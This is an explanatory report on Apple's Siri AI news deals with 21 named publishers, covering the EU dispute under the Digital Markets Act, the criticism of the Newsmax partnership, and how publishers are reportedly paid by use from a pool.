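Apple and Google gave no financial or technical details in January, according to *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The often repeated price of about $1 billion a year comes from reporting before the announcement, as Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) shows, and Apple has not confirmed it. If the figure is right, Apple pays Google about 20 times what OpenAI reportedly pays News Corp.

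### Whose search index supplies the pages

A language model based on Gemini can write answers using material from a search index, which is a stored and organised collection of web pages. The index does not have to be Google's, so Apple could combine a model developed with Google with its own index.

Most of the public evidence suggests that Siri uses Apple's own index to find web pages for its answers. Apple names its crawler, Applebot, as a source of those pages and ranks search results itself. The January statement with Google covers models and cloud technology but does not mention search.

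Google could still have a role. Apple could, for example, buy results from Google for questions that its own index handles badly, but whether it does is not publicly known.

If Siri AI relies only on Apple's index, blocking Applebot should keep a publisher's pages out of Siri AI's answers. If Google also supplies pages, blocking Applebot may not be enough for a publisher that admits Google's crawler. A publisher without an Apple contract could test this by blocking Applebot, publishing a fact that appears nowhere else, and asking Siri AI about it. A link to the story would suggest that Apple had another source of pages.

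Apple's controls are also crude. A publisher can mark a page as subscriber-only, but PPC Land points out that the publisher cannot exclude only part of it from AI answers. A newspaper that shows everyone the first two paragraphs of a story therefore cannot offer Siri AI only those paragraphs, though a contract could allow finer distinctions.

### The release and the first reviews

Apple presented Siri AI at its developers' conference on 8 June 2026 and released a test version to developers that day. It released the public beta in English on 14 September with the version 27 operating systems, 27 months after it first showed the new Siri. It added the five other languages on 26 October.

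People can ask a news question in more places than before. On an iPad or a Mac, Siri AI is built into Spotlight, the search box that also opens apps. A separate Siri app keeps past conversations, and users can ask follow-up questions. Siri AI can also answer questions about text on the screen, so someone with an article open could presumably ask about it without Apple having to find it first. That would avoid many of the search errors researchers found in other assistants.

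The launch material offered publishers little. Search Engine Journal found no mention of source links in either of Apple's two main June press releases. The only mention was on the Applebot support page.

Siri AI is limited to certain devices and regions, and users must opt in. Its audience in 2026 is therefore far smaller than PhoneArena implied when it wrote that Siri AI ships by default to "well over a billion iPhones". That figure is a better indication of how many people Apple could eventually reach.

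Early reviews were mixed. Engadget found that the assistant could answer complex questions (*iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14*, 2026). PhoneArena judged it worse than Gemini and complained of a bug that cut it off in the middle of a prompt. Apple's models are based on Gemini, so the difference may come from Apple's changes or the surrounding software.

Neither of those verdicts was about news, so the most relevant evidence from before the deals is still the gaps in news coverage that John Voorhees noticed over the summer. When the press reported in August that Apple was negotiating with publishers, there was some sign of a problem, but no one had publicly measured its size.

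### The dispute with the EU

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU law that limits how large technology companies, which it calls gatekeepers, can favour their own products. The European Commission enforces it and can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. The law applies to Apple's iPhone and iPad operating systems, among other services. Article 6(7) requires Apple to let other companies use the same features of those systems that its own services use. If Siri AI can read messages and operate apps, Apple must let a competing assistant do the equivalent when the user consents.

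Siri AI is available on the Mac and Vision Pro in the EU because the DMA does not cover their operating systems (Lefebvre, 2026, *Siri AI en Europe*). It is not available there on the Apple Watch, because the watch needs a paired iPhone that also has Siri AI. Apple's main release on 8 June listed the watch among the devices that would have Siri AI in the EU, but a separate notice on the DMA that day correctly left it out.

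#### Apple's account

In its notice *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), Apple argued that regulators had adopted an "extreme interpretation" of the Digital Markets Act. It said this would require it to let any assistant read private data and control other apps, without essential protections, as soon as Siri AI launched. Apple warned that attackers can hijack AI systems to steal passwords or alter files.

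Apple proposed the Trusted System Agent, software that would act as an intermediary between other companies' assistants and the data on a device. Competing assistants could use the same features as Siri AI, but only through this software. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI first and introduce the agent gradually over 18 months. Apple said the Commission had rejected this plan and all the company's other proposals.

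#### The Commission's account

The Commission replied that nothing in the DMA stops Apple from launching new products, and that Apple alone decided to withhold Siri AI. According to the European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*, Apple never developed a concrete proposal that would comply with the law, "beyond asking for an exemption" of 18 months or more. The Commission argued that such an exemption would be illegal and could entrench Apple's position while the market for AI assistants was still forming. ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) reported that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier compared granting one to a police officer exempting a driver from the speed limit.

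#### Where the two accounts conflict

Apple and the Commission seem to be describing the same 18 months. Apple calls the period a gradual introduction, while the Commission calls it an exemption because Siri AI would have had a long head start over its competitors.

They also disagree about how detailed Apple's proposal was. The technology writer John Gruber quoted a Financial Times report that Apple had first suggested the intermediary in November 2025 but had not built it because it wanted assurances first. In Gruber's account, Apple sent a team, including engineers, to Brussels, and the Commission in effect told them that it would not judge the system's compliance until Apple had built it. Gruber (2026) thinks it unreasonable to expect Apple to spend up to two years on software for the EU that regulators might then reject.

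Gruber finds Apple more credible partly because it spoke on the record, while the Financial Times quoted an unnamed Commission official. But the Commission makes much the same claim openly in its Q&A. Outsiders can't tell which side is right without seeing the proposal.

Apple's warning about missing protections is easier to assess because the Commission states that a gatekeeper may take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to protect its system's integrity. The law therefore allows some safeguards, although Apple could reasonably want to know in advance which ones the Commission would accept.

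A July 2026 decision by the Commission gives some indication. It specified which Android features Google must open to competing AI assistants. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) reports that twelve of the thirteen features in the draft remained, but five now fell under a certification scheme run by Google. The Commission was evidently willing to let a gatekeeper screen access to some features. Gruber still doubted that Apple would ever accept the Android requirements, such as letting other assistants run in the background without restriction.

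The German technology site mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) called the DMA a pretext, arguing that Apple could have launched Siri AI in the EU without certain extras and that the software was probably unfinished. The first argument has some force for news, since Siri AI doesn't need access to a user's messages to answer a question from the web. But even a reduced Siri AI would have privileges that competitors might demand, such as its place in the system's search box. The second argument is weaker, because Apple released the same unfinished software in other countries and on Macs in the EU.

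#### Signs of progress

Tim Cook and Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, discussed the matter by video on 30 June, according to *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* (Stanciuc, 2026). Apple's public tone also softened. In June it had accused regulators of a "refusal to engage constructively", but by 13 October a footnote described Apple as working constructively with the EU, according to *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU* (Schwuchow, 2026). That day Apple also announced HomeView, a home device with a screen and speaker, which it was not going to sell in the EU.

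Apple has given no launch date for Siri AI in the EU. *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026) reports that in early October Bloomberg's Mark Gurman considered a delay of about five months the best case. In November mobiFlip reported that a podcaster, citing a conversation at an Apple event, had said the outlook was more optimistic than the footnote suggested. The site guessed that Siri AI would reach EU iPhones in spring 2027, with support for German.

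## The publishers that signed, and those that did not

Twelve of the 21 organisations that Apple named on 30 November 2026 are American. Britain and Canada have three each, and Australia, New Zealand and South Korea have one each.

| Kind | United States | Britain | Canada | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News agency | Associated Press | – | – | – |
| Public broadcaster | – | BBC | – | Australian Broadcasting Corporation; RNZ (New Zealand) |
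| Commercial broadcaster | CNN; Newsmax | – | – | – |
| Newspaper or digital news company | Axios; Los Angeles Times; USA TODAY Co.; The Washington Post | The Guardian; The Telegraph | The Globe and Mail; Postmedia; Toronto Star | The Chosun Daily (South Korea) |
| Magazine or magazine group | The Atlantic; Condé Nast; Hearst; People Inc.; Sports Illustrated | – | – | – |

Some of these companies fit in more than one row. Hearst owns newspapers and television stations as well as magazines, and Apple did not specify which of them their contract covers.

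*Apple Partners With CNN, Associated Press on Siri AI Push* (Welch, 2026) reported "at least 21" partners. *Apple Puts Newsmax Inside Siri After Trump's FTC Warning* (Shalev, 2026) reported 25, apparently by adding four local newspapers that Apple listed under USA TODAY Co. The number of contracts may be higher than either figure, because Apple followed the names with "and many more", which most naturally means that it has already signed some unnamed publishers.

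### What one signature brings in

The table lists USA TODAY Co., formerly Gannett, as one entry, but the company has more than 200 newsrooms across the United States, according to Inquisitr. Apple named four of its local titles: The Arizona Republic, The Detroit News, The Indianapolis Star and The Tennessean. USA TODAY Co. said Siri AI can draw on its work to answer questions about a national headline or the user's hometown.

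These local newspapers could improve Siri AI's answers more than another national outlet would, because national outlets mostly cover the same events. If someone in Nashville asks how the city council voted last night, The Tennessean may be one of very few newsrooms that sent a reporter.

The amount of local reporting the named partners offer in a city therefore depends on who owns its paper. The list does not include McClatchy, which publishes the Miami Herald and The Sacramento Bee, or Lee Enterprises, another large newspaper chain. Unless McClatchy is among the unnamed partners, the deals help Siri less with questions about Miami's city council than with questions about Nashville's.

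The magazine groups broaden the range of subjects covered more than the range of places. Condé Nast publishes Vogue, Wired and The New Yorker, and People Inc. publishes People and Food & Wine. Siri AI answers general questions as well as questions about the news, so a recipe or a product review could be as useful to Apple as a political story. Apple has not published a list of the titles included for either group.

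In Canada, Apple signed Postmedia, which owns the National Post and newspapers in many cities, as well as the Toronto Star and The Globe and Mail, two of the country's biggest dailies. Together they make up a large part of Canada's English-language newspaper industry. All three companies sued OpenAI in November 2024, along with The Canadian Press and the public broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada, neither of which Apple named as a partner. Canadian publishers had no comparable AI licences earlier in 2026, so the Apple contracts are among the first of their kind in the country.

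### What the publishers said

Under the partnerships, Apple pays publishers for their news, according to *Apple will pay publishers to feature news in Siri AI answers* (Scire, 2026). Several publishers wanted the public to know what Apple was paying for.

In the Associated Press statement *AP news is now available through Siri AI*, chief revenue officer Kristin Heitmann called for commercial models that "both protect intellectual property and provide fair compensation", but she did not explain what would be fair. The statement also does not mention training, the length of the agreement or how Siri AI must credit AP stories.

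According to Inquisitr, a CNN spokesperson said the deal fitted an AI strategy "that ensures the safeguarding of its intellectual property" and that CNN was talking to other companies. Michael Reed, chief executive of USA TODAY Co., said Apple "values intellectual property" and described the contract as extending a relationship that already covered the App Store, Apple Podcasts, Apple News and Apple News+.

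Reed also said that "accurate answers start with trusted journalism", and Heitmann said that "accurate answers start with factual, nonpartisan and independent reporting". Apple may have suggested some of the language, since the two executives work at different companies and used the same phrase in announcements about the same programme, but this could be a coincidence.

If so, Apple did not use the part about property. Its release never mentions intellectual property or licensing, and describes the deals as continuing Apple's "long-standing support of the journalism industry". Google had also avoided the word "licensing" in its first AI deals with publishers, and both companies may have had legal reasons.

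The BBC focused more on its audience. Its Peter Archer wrote that people increasingly use AI services to follow events, and that "trusted, impartial journalism has never been more important".

Apple was vague about timing, but the AP's stories may have reached Siri AI before the BBC's. In the headlines of their announcements, the AP says its news "is now available", while the BBC says its journalism is "to be included".

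### Public broadcasters

The BBC, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) and RNZ depend mainly on public money. If they gave their journalism to Apple for nothing, the public would be subsidising one of the world's richest companies, though critics could object to tying journalism the public has already paid for to a commercial product. Income from such deals can pay for more reporting. In 2021 the ABC used money from agreements with Google and Facebook to hire journalists in regional Australia.

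The BBC works under a Royal Charter and an agreement with the British government. These allow it to earn commercial income but require it to keep that business separate from services funded by the television licence fee. Its commercial activities must fit its public mission, make commercial sense, and avoid damaging its reputation or distorting the market. It is unclear whether the BBC counts the Apple deal as commercial trading or as another way to distribute a public service, and so which rules apply. A requirement to protect its reputation would be the hardest to meet, because Apple's software put false headlines under the BBC's name two years earlier.

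In October 2023 the BBC said that taking its content without permission to train AI models was not in the public interest, and that it wanted structured agreements with technology companies. In June 2025 it threatened Perplexity with an injunction unless the company stopped copying BBC content, deleted what it held and proposed compensation. Perplexity called the claims "manipulative and opportunistic". An agreement with Apple is consistent with both positions, because the BBC wanted companies to get permission and pay, and never ruled out AI use of its content.

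Publishers that refuse every AI company may also be left out of assistants' answers, as the BBC's absence from ChatGPT's answers in an early 2026 test suggests. A subscription newspaper can accept being missing from a free assistant more easily than a broadcaster that aims to reach everyone.

The ABC's managing director, Hugh Marks, said at a media lecture in 2026 that the broadcaster was in commercial negotiations with Anthropic over AI training, and that Anthropic was particularly interested in radio and audio. Capital Brief (2026) reported that Anthropic denied this and said it was "surprised by these comments". If Marks's account of the ABC's side was right, the broadcaster had no objection in principle to selling training rights, but that doesn't show that it sold any to Apple.

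In an earlier email to staff, Marks and the ABC's chief people officer, Deena Amorelli, argued that public broadcasters would inevitably use AI and had to "shape the use of AI on their terms", according to Cyber Daily. The ABC was then testing software that turned its broadcasts into articles, and one employee in the trial had needed to make only minor corrections. Staff can correct those articles before publication, but they cannot check each answer that Siri AI generates from an ABC story, so the ABC's control over those answers depends on its contract with Apple.

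In Australia and New Zealand, Apple has named only one partner per country, in each case a public broadcaster. Commercial competitors such as Nine, which publishes The Sydney Morning Herald, and Stuff in New Zealand might reasonably complain if Siri AI sent readers mostly to a publicly funded rival. More regional partners would reduce that problem.

### Six languages, mostly English partners

Siri AI works in six languages, but 20 of the 21 named partners publish mainly in English. The exception is the South Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo. Apple called it The Chosun Daily, which is also the title of its English edition. Apple presumably wants the Korean stories too, since it promises "locally relevant" news.

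No named partner works mainly in French, Japanese, Portuguese or Spanish, but several have services in those languages. The BBC publishes news in Spanish and Portuguese, CNN has a Spanish-language service, and Condé Nast produces local editions of Vogue. Apple has not said whether its contracts cover any of these services or editions.

The dispute with the EU probably explains part of the gap. Siri AI is not available on iPhones in France, Spain or Portugal, so contracts with newspapers there would bring Apple little for now. The dispute does not explain why there are no publishers from Japan, Brazil, Mexico or Quebec. Apple plans to add regional partners as Siri AI reaches more users, but the five newer languages had arrived five weeks before the announcement.

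When someone in Osaka asks about a local election in Japanese, Siri AI can still use open Japanese web pages. If it relies on an English-language partner instead, it may miss local details or give a different figure from the one in the Japanese press. Other chatbots have made the same kind of mistake in Hindi. Apple named no Indian publisher, even though India has a large English-language press, so adding more languages will not fill every gap.

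### The missing names

The New York Times, News Corp, Reuters and the Financial Times are also absent from Apple's list. All four have licensed their work to at least one other AI company, so none of them refuses such deals on principle. The reasons are not publicly known. Apple might not have made them an offer, talks might be continuing, or some of them might be among the "many more".

The Times has had the most public disagreements with Apple and left Apple News in 2020 partly because the app gave it few direct relationships with readers. Siri AI's source links lead to the publisher's own platform, which addresses part of that complaint, although the links do little if few people tap them. The Washington Post, like the Times, turned down Apple's subscription bundle, News+, but is now a Siri AI partner, so a publisher's past objection to the bundle is weak evidence of its view of these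 deals.

Apple reportedly approached Condé Nast, NBC News and IAC about training rights in late 2023. Condé Nast is now a partner, and so is People Inc., which then belonged to IAC under the name Dotdash Meredith. Apple did not name NBC News as a partner.

Siri AI also draws on open web pages, so Apple may use articles from a free news site that allows Applebot but is not on the list, without paying for them. Siri AI probably has little text to work with from an unlisted newspaper that has a paywall.

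The Tom's Guide article *Apple’s Siri news fix has a big Gen Z problem* criticised the whole approach before Apple named the publishers. The writer wanted AI companies to pay publishers, but argued that established publishers alone no longer reflect how people follow the news. Many people, especially younger ones, also rely on podcasts, independent journalists and witnesses' videos, which sometimes appear before a large newsroom has the story.

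The publishers on the list are all established organisations. Axios, founded in 2016, is probably the youngest. The earliest video of an event is among the hardest material to verify, and the writer did not want Siri AI to treat every viral post as fact. Independent journalists have a stronger claim to inclusion than people who post viral videos, since many do original reporting, but Apple has announced no way for a single reporter to join the programme.

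### The argument over Newsmax

Most of the criticism concerned Newsmax, an American cable channel and website whose chief executive, Christopher Ruddy, belongs to Donald Trump's Mar-a-Lago club. Darcy (2026) reported in *Apple’s Rotten Source*, published in the media newsletter Status, that Apple's choice had outraged news executives, one of whom called the company "rotten to the core". A former Apple executive also criticised the choice. Darcy found it contradictory that Apple would seek more accurate answers from an outlet that had spread lies about the 2020 election.

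After that election, Newsmax gave airtime to the lawyer Sidney Powell, who claimed that voting machines had moved and deleted votes for Trump. Two voting technology companies, Smartmatic and Dominion, sued. Newsmax agreed to pay $107 million in total to settle the cases, according to Shalev. Neither case reached a verdict, but Crosby and Sims (2026), in *Apple AI will promote far-right propaganda*, note that judges had already made several rulings in the two companies' favour.

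Crosby and Sims also describe recent cases. In October 2026 the Newsmax host Rob Finnerty blamed a Covid vaccine for blood clots in the lungs of the American football player Jalen Hurts. On the day of Apple's announcement, Newsmax published an interview in which a Republican member of Congress, Anna Paulina Luna, accused the US foreign aid agency of money laundering. Newsmax did not mention that recently released government files contained no evidence for her claim. Their example of a host praising a Republican campaign advertisement shows political bias but no factual error, so it does not support the case about accuracy.

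NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, gives Newsmax 20 points out of 100 and says it "severely violates basic journalism standards". Wikipedia's editors discourage citing Newsmax. Apple says Apple News is "not intended" for outlets that publish factual inaccuracies or fail to follow widely accepted journalistic standards. Crosby and Sims think Newsmax clearly fails that standard, but Apple wrote it for Apple News and has not published one for Siri AI's partners.

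#### Pressure from Washington

In February 2026 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, wrote to Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, about allegations that Apple News suppressed conservative publications. He relied on a report by the Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog. According to Associated Press' *Trump’s FTC chief says he’s not the ‘speech police’* (2026), the report found that none of 620 top stories in the app in January came from a conservative source. In a letter supporting Ferguson, Senator Blackburn's office cited a Fox Business article saying that 440 of the 620 came from left-of-centre outlets.

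The watchdog counted the AP as "leftist", although many newspapers of all political leanings print its stories. Classifying the AP as centrist would reduce the count of 440, but there would still be no stories from conservative sources.

Ferguson based his legal argument on consumer protection, since the FTC can act against companies that mislead customers. Bloomberg Law's *Apple CEO Tim Cook Questioned by FTC Chair Over News Curation* (2026) reported that he asked Apple to check whether its choice of stories matched its terms of service and what it told users. It was not a strong threat, because the Supreme Court wrote in Moody v. NetChoice (2024) that a platform's selection of other people's speech can itself be protected expression. But Apple has so much business before the government that it might want to avoid a dispute anyway.

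It is unknown whether the letter led to the Newsmax deal. The letter came nine months before the deal and concerned Apple News. The AP also listed four right-leaning sources that the watchdog had found missing from the app: Fox News, the New York Post, the Daily Wire and Breitbart News. Apple named none of them as partners for Siri AI. The Newsmax deal may have an ordinary commercial explanation, since Newsmax also announced an AI content partnership with Meta.

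#### Breadth and reliability

Ruddy defended the deal by saying that AI platforms should offer "a broad diversity of credible news sources and perspectives". This argument is reasonable even for people who distrust Newsmax. A search page shows competing headlines, but an assistant gives one answer, so users don't see the outlets it leaves out. Users who think the sources all lean one way may also stop trusting the answers.

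Newsmax can also be a good source for some things, such as what Luna said in its interview with her. The interview is poor evidence that the accusation is true, but an assistant could correctly cite it by writing "Luna told Newsmax that..."

Apple could offer a range of political views without Newsmax, though. The Telegraph and Chosun Ilbo are both conservative newspapers, and many of the complaints about Newsmax concern false claims, which a conservative outlet can avoid making. If Apple held outlets of every political leaning to a minimum standard of accuracy, it could keep that range while excluding the publishers with the worst records.

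Choosing who sets the standard is difficult. Conservatives have accused NewsGuard of bias, and the FTC has investigated it. Apple could write its own rules, but it would then have to apply them to all its partners. In November 2023, the site Futurism reported that Sports Illustrated's website had published product reviews under invented authors with AI-generated portraits. The magazine's publisher at the time blamed an outside supplier, and a different company now runs the magazine. A serious standard would need to specify how long such an episode counts against an outlet and what the outlet must do to recover.

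The other partners also have an interest in the answer, because their names may appear beside Newsmax's and because Apple reportedly pays publishers from a shared pool according to use. Two people described this arrangement to The Information for *Apple Pays Publishers From a Revenue Pool*.

Apple could leave Newsmax's stories out of Siri AI's answers about vaccines or election fraud, or use them only for statements by the people Newsmax interviews. It could also name Newsmax in the text of an answer, so that a listener would know where a claim came from. Apple has not explained whether a partner's record affects how Siri AI ranks its stories. The contracts cover past reporting as well as new stories, so the question also applies to anything Newsmax still has online from the weeks after the 2020 election.

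## How the publishers are reportedly paid

Apple calls its agreements with the publishers commercial, but it has not disclosed how much it pays or how it calculates the payments. Public accounts of the payments come mainly from two news reports that relied on unnamed sources. The Wall Street Journal described Apple's proposal in August 2026, during the talks, and The Information described the deals on 30 November, the day Apple announced them. Other outlets added details that are harder to trace.

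### The August proposal and the November deals

Alexandra Bruell reported in the Journal on 12 August that Apple had spent recent months approaching publishers about multiyear deals for current news and information. According to her report, as quoted by Mendes in *Apple seeks publisher deals to give Siri AI better access*, Apple had proposed variable compensation, "with payments made to partner publishers when their content is used", and had discussed "a possible nine-figure budget". Apple declined to comment to the Journal.

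Nine figures can be anything from $100 million to just under $1 billion. The quoted passage is also unclear about whether the budget was for one year or a whole multiyear deal. If Apple meant $100 million to last three years, publishers would share about $33 million a year.

The Journal contrasted the proposal with the usual AI deal, in which a publisher gets a guaranteed fee for broad access to its content. The Next Web's *Apple wants to pay publishers per use, not per year* pointed out that the Journal had an interest in the subject because its owner, News Corp, supplies news through Apple's services. The Journal disclosed this, and nothing suggests that the connection distorted the story.

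The Information's *Apple Pays Publishers From a Revenue Pool to Improve its Siri AI* cited two people familiar with the deals, who said Apple pays publishers based on how much it uses their content, from a pool of money it has set aside. This is better evidence about the contracts than the August story because it concerns signed deals rather than an offer. But it rests on two unnamed people, and Apple did not respond to Scire's request for comment.

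The two accounts agree that payment depends on use, but they may differ on what happens to unspent money. A budget can be a limit that Apple never reaches, whereas a pool is normally divided among publishers in full. Some outlets blurred this distinction in August. ICT Business' *Apple Seeking to Pay for Long-Term Siri AI News Access*, for instance, described a "nine-figure payout pool" where the Journal had written "budget".

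### Terms that are harder to trace

Outlets disagree about the source of the often repeated $100 million figure. According to Thesis9, Macworld credited The Information with reporting a fixed pool of that size, while India Today credited the Journal with reporting at least $100 million, possibly far more.

India Today probably based its number on the Journal's phrase, since $100 million is the smallest nine-figure sum. PhoneArena had done the same in August, when it wrote of a "$100+ million deal" and then of "hundreds of millions of dollars". If Macworld relayed The Information correctly, a second set of sources, describing the signed deals, supports the figure. But Macworld may have taken it from the August coverage, in which case there is only one set. For now, $100 million is best treated as the low end of a reported range.

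India Today also reported that publishers can leave if the deal does not work for them financially, and that they can refuse to let Apple train models on their stories and still appear in Siri AI's answers. Thesis9 relayed both terms without naming an original source and could not confirm them with Apple or the publishers.

An easy exit is plausible. Publishers with no guaranteed fee would have good reason to ask for one, and it would cost Apple little.

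The reported choice over training closely resembles the controls Apple already offers every website, which cover training, search and generated answers separately. India Today may have been describing a clause in the contracts, or just these controls. The difference matters if Apple receives partners' stories through a direct feed. The Applebot-Extended control covers only pages that Apple's crawler has collected, so a publisher would need a promise in its contract to keep a feed out of training.

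### A fee for each use, or a share of a pool

"Paid by use" can mean a per-use fee, like the one Microsoft pays People Inc., or a share of a usage-based pool, as in Apple News+. With a pool, Apple sets the total in advance and calculates each publisher's share:

payment = pool × (the publisher's uses ÷ all uses)

"All uses" here means all uses of partner publishers' content. If Apple also counted uses of open web pages whose owners it doesn't pay, part of the pool would go unpaid.

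In an invented example, the pool is $100 million a year and Siri AI uses partners' stories 10 billion times. Each use is then worth one cent, and a publisher with 200 million uses earns $2 million. A fee of one cent per use, or a flat fee of $2 million, would pay the same. The three arrangements produce different results once the numbers change:

| What happens | Usage-based pool of $100 million | Fee of one cent per use | Flat fee |
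|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion uses in total, 200 million of them the publisher's | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Total uses double, the publisher's stay the same | $1 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Total uses double, and so do the publisher's | $2 million | $4 million | $2 million |
| Total uses halve, and so do the publisher's | $2 million | $1 million | $2 million |

In the second row, the publisher loses half its income although Siri AI uses its work as often as before. In the third, Siri AI uses the publisher's work twice as often, but the publisher earns no more. A publisher in a pool earns more only if use of its work grows faster than use of the other partners' work, or if Apple enlarges the pool.

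In August, several outlets, including KNTS in *Apple reportedly wants to pay news publishers*, argued that Apple's offer could be better than a flat fee if Siri AI becomes popular, or worse if people rarely ask it about the news. That is true of a per-use fee, but if the pool is fixed, the assistant's overall popularity doesn't change the total publishers receive.

The Next Web objected that payment by use has no guaranteed minimum, so a publisher whose reporting Siri AI rarely uses earns very little. This is true of any single publisher. But if Apple pays out the whole pool, publishers as a group have a guaranteed minimum, which a per-use fee doesn't give them. That would help them while Siri AI is in beta and has a small audience.

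A pool also makes each partner's income depend on how many others join. If Apple signed more publishers and their stories added 2.5 billion uses to the original 10 billion, the publisher with 200 million uses would get $1.6 million instead of $2 million, even though its stories were used just as often. Apple has promised to add global and regional publishers, and its existing partners have a financial reason to oppose this unless the pool grows too.

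The reports do not rule out a third possibility, that Apple pays a set fee for each use out of the money it has set aside and keeps whatever remains at the end of the year. "Out of a pool" would describe that too. Publishers would then face the main disadvantages of both other arrangements, because they would have no guaranteed minimum as a group and would earn nothing from further use once the money ran out.

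### What counts as a use

Apple has not defined a "use", and news outlets describe it differently. Cult of Mac wrote that Apple would pay when content is "used or displayed", while ICT Business wrote that payment could depend on how often Siri "relies on or cites" a publisher's reporting. An assistant can easily rely on reporting without citing it, or the reverse.

The number of uses Apple counts depends on how it defines a use. Suppose Siri AI fetches eight partner stories to tell the commuter in Toronto whether the transit strike is over. It selects passages from five, writes the answer from three and links to two, and the commuter taps one link. Apple could count this as eight uses, or as five, three, two or one.

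Apple can easily count the stories that are fetched, but paying for all of them would reward some that turned out to be irrelevant. Users can see links, but paying only for linked stories would leave some work unpaid. On the day of the announcement, some of the news summaries that Scire got from Siri AI had no link to support them, so no publisher would earn anything from those. Most publishers would probably consider it fairest to count the stories that contributed to the text. But a model mixes its sources as it writes, so software would have to estimate each story's contribution, as ProRata's does.

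#### One source or several

Suppose one answer draws on a single publisher's story and another draws on stories from four other publishers. If Apple counts every source in full, there are five uses and each publisher gets a fifth of the money. If it counts each answer as one use and splits it equally among the sources, the first publisher gets half and the other four get an eighth each.

The first method is better for publishers that cover the same events as everyone else, because their stories often appear in a group, while the second is better for a newsroom that was the only one to report a story. Payment "by use" in a contract could mean either method.

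With a per-use fee, this choice would also affect how much Apple pays, because five uses cost more than two. With a pool, Apple pays the same total whichever method it chooses, and the choice only affects how publishers split the money. A pool therefore gives Apple less reason to define "use" narrowly, but partners could argue with each other over the definition.

#### The writer or the host

When Scire asked Siri AI for the day's top news, one of the two links led to a USA TODAY Co. story on Yahoo News. USA TODAY Co. is a named partner, but Yahoo is not. USA TODAY Co. earns from that answer if Apple credits the organisation that wrote the story, but gets nothing if Apple credits the site hosting it. In that case, Apple may have no contract to pay Yahoo either.

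The Associated Press probably has more at stake here than any other partner, since many people read its stories on other organisations' sites. If Siri AI used an AP story from The Washington Post's website and Apple counted by address, Apple would pay the Post for the AP's work. Apple could avoid this by taking the AP's stories directly from the agency and recognising copies elsewhere. It would need reliable data on who wrote each syndicated story, and other assistants have often misattributed such stories.

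### Who counts, and who can check

Apple's software chooses the sources for each answer, so Apple has to count how often each publisher's work is used, at least at first. The Next Web wrote that publishers can audit payment by use only if they can see the count. In August, TechRepublic listed usage reporting and payment calculations among the unresolved terms. Neither Apple nor any partner publisher has publicly explained them since.

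ICT Business suggested that the arrangement would offer publishers "greater visibility into usage". It might, but Apple could count usage and pay by it without showing publishers the count. Apple's privacy notice leaves the company room to share aggregated data of this kind.

A publisher paid a fee for each use only needs to check the count of its own uses, but one paid from a pool must also check the total for all publishers, because Apple could count that publisher's uses correctly and still underpay it by overcounting everyone else's. Checking the total requires records about competitors, which Apple is unlikely to show to each partner. An outside auditor could examine all the records in confidence and certify the result, much as auditors have long certified newspapers' circulation figures for advertisers.

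Privacy makes the auditor's job harder because, if Apple's servers keep no personal data, as the company says, there may be no list of questions and answers to check. Apple can still count uses without keeping the questions, but an auditor would then have to inspect and test the counting software.

If Apple reported uses story by story, a publisher could test the count by picking an obscure article from its archive, asking Siri AI 50 questions that only this article answers, and checking whether the article's count rises by about 50. This would catch a large error in recording uses, but it would not show whether the total for all partners was right or whether Siri AI had unfairly favoured other publishers' stories.

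### What each form of payment rewards

The clearest advantage of a pool for Apple is a predictable cost. In the example, if the number of uses doubled, Apple's bill under a one-cent fee would rise from $100 million to $200 million, while the pool would still cost $100 million. But Apple could get the same protection by capping total per-use fees, so this alone doesn't explain why it would choose a pool.

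A pool also removes an incentive that could make the answers worse. With a per-use fee, Apple saves the fee whenever Siri AI answers from a free web page instead of a partner's story, even if the partner's story is better. If Apple instead pays a flat fee or pays out a pool in full, it pays the same amount whichever source Siri AI uses, so it can let Siri AI choose the best one.

#### General news and local news

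Thesis9 suggested that a usage-based pool could favour large general-news brands over smaller or specialist titles. The large brands will probably get more uses in total, because far more people ask about a presidential election than about a city council. Whether they will also earn more per story is less certain. Several partners cover any national event, so Siri AI can divide its uses among them. The Tennessean, however, may be the only partner that covered a council vote in Nashville, and it would then get every use. The large brands' advantage also depends on how Siri AI ranks its sources, which Apple controls.

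A publisher's location affects its income too. If one pool covers all countries, RNZ can expect only a small share from domestic news, because New Zealand has about five million people. The Next Web noted that European publishers have a similar problem. They could sign a contract but would earn little from readers at home while Siri AI is unavailable on iPhones in the EU. No one has reported whether Apple sets aside a separate sum for each country.

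A pool is attractive to small publishers because adding a little-used site costs Apple almost nothing beyond the paperwork. The site's payments come out of the other partners' shares, and Apple doesn't have to estimate in advance what the site is worth. This makes it easier for Apple to answer the complaint that it deals only with the largest publications. A large publisher that can negotiate a good flat fee has less reason to like a pool.

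#### Investigations

Payment per use does not depend on what a story cost to produce. At one cent a use, an investigation that cost $300,000 would need 30 million uses to cover its costs. A page giving the starting time of a popular football match takes a few minutes to write and could be more profitable. Publishers made a similar complaint about Apple News+.

Once a newspaper publishes an investigation, other outlets report its findings, and Siri AI can answer from those reports instead of the original. If those outlets are partners, they earn money from the newspaper's discovery while the newspaper's own share of the pool shrinks.

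Still, the objection is easy to overstate. Apple's contracts cover past reporting as well as new stories, and people may ask about a major investigation for years, while hardly anyone asks about last month's football results. Publishers can also sell the same investigation to subscribers and other AI companies, so Siri AI doesn't need to cover its full cost. And a flat fee doesn't reward investigations directly, because a publisher receives the same amount whether it spends the money on reporters or on rewriting press releases.

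A flat fee gives a publisher income it can plan around. An editor deciding whether to give two reporters six months for an investigation needs to know next year's income, and income from a pool depends on the number of partners, what people ask Siri and Apple's ranking. A guaranteed minimum, with payment by use on top, would reduce this uncertainty, but none of the reports mentions one.

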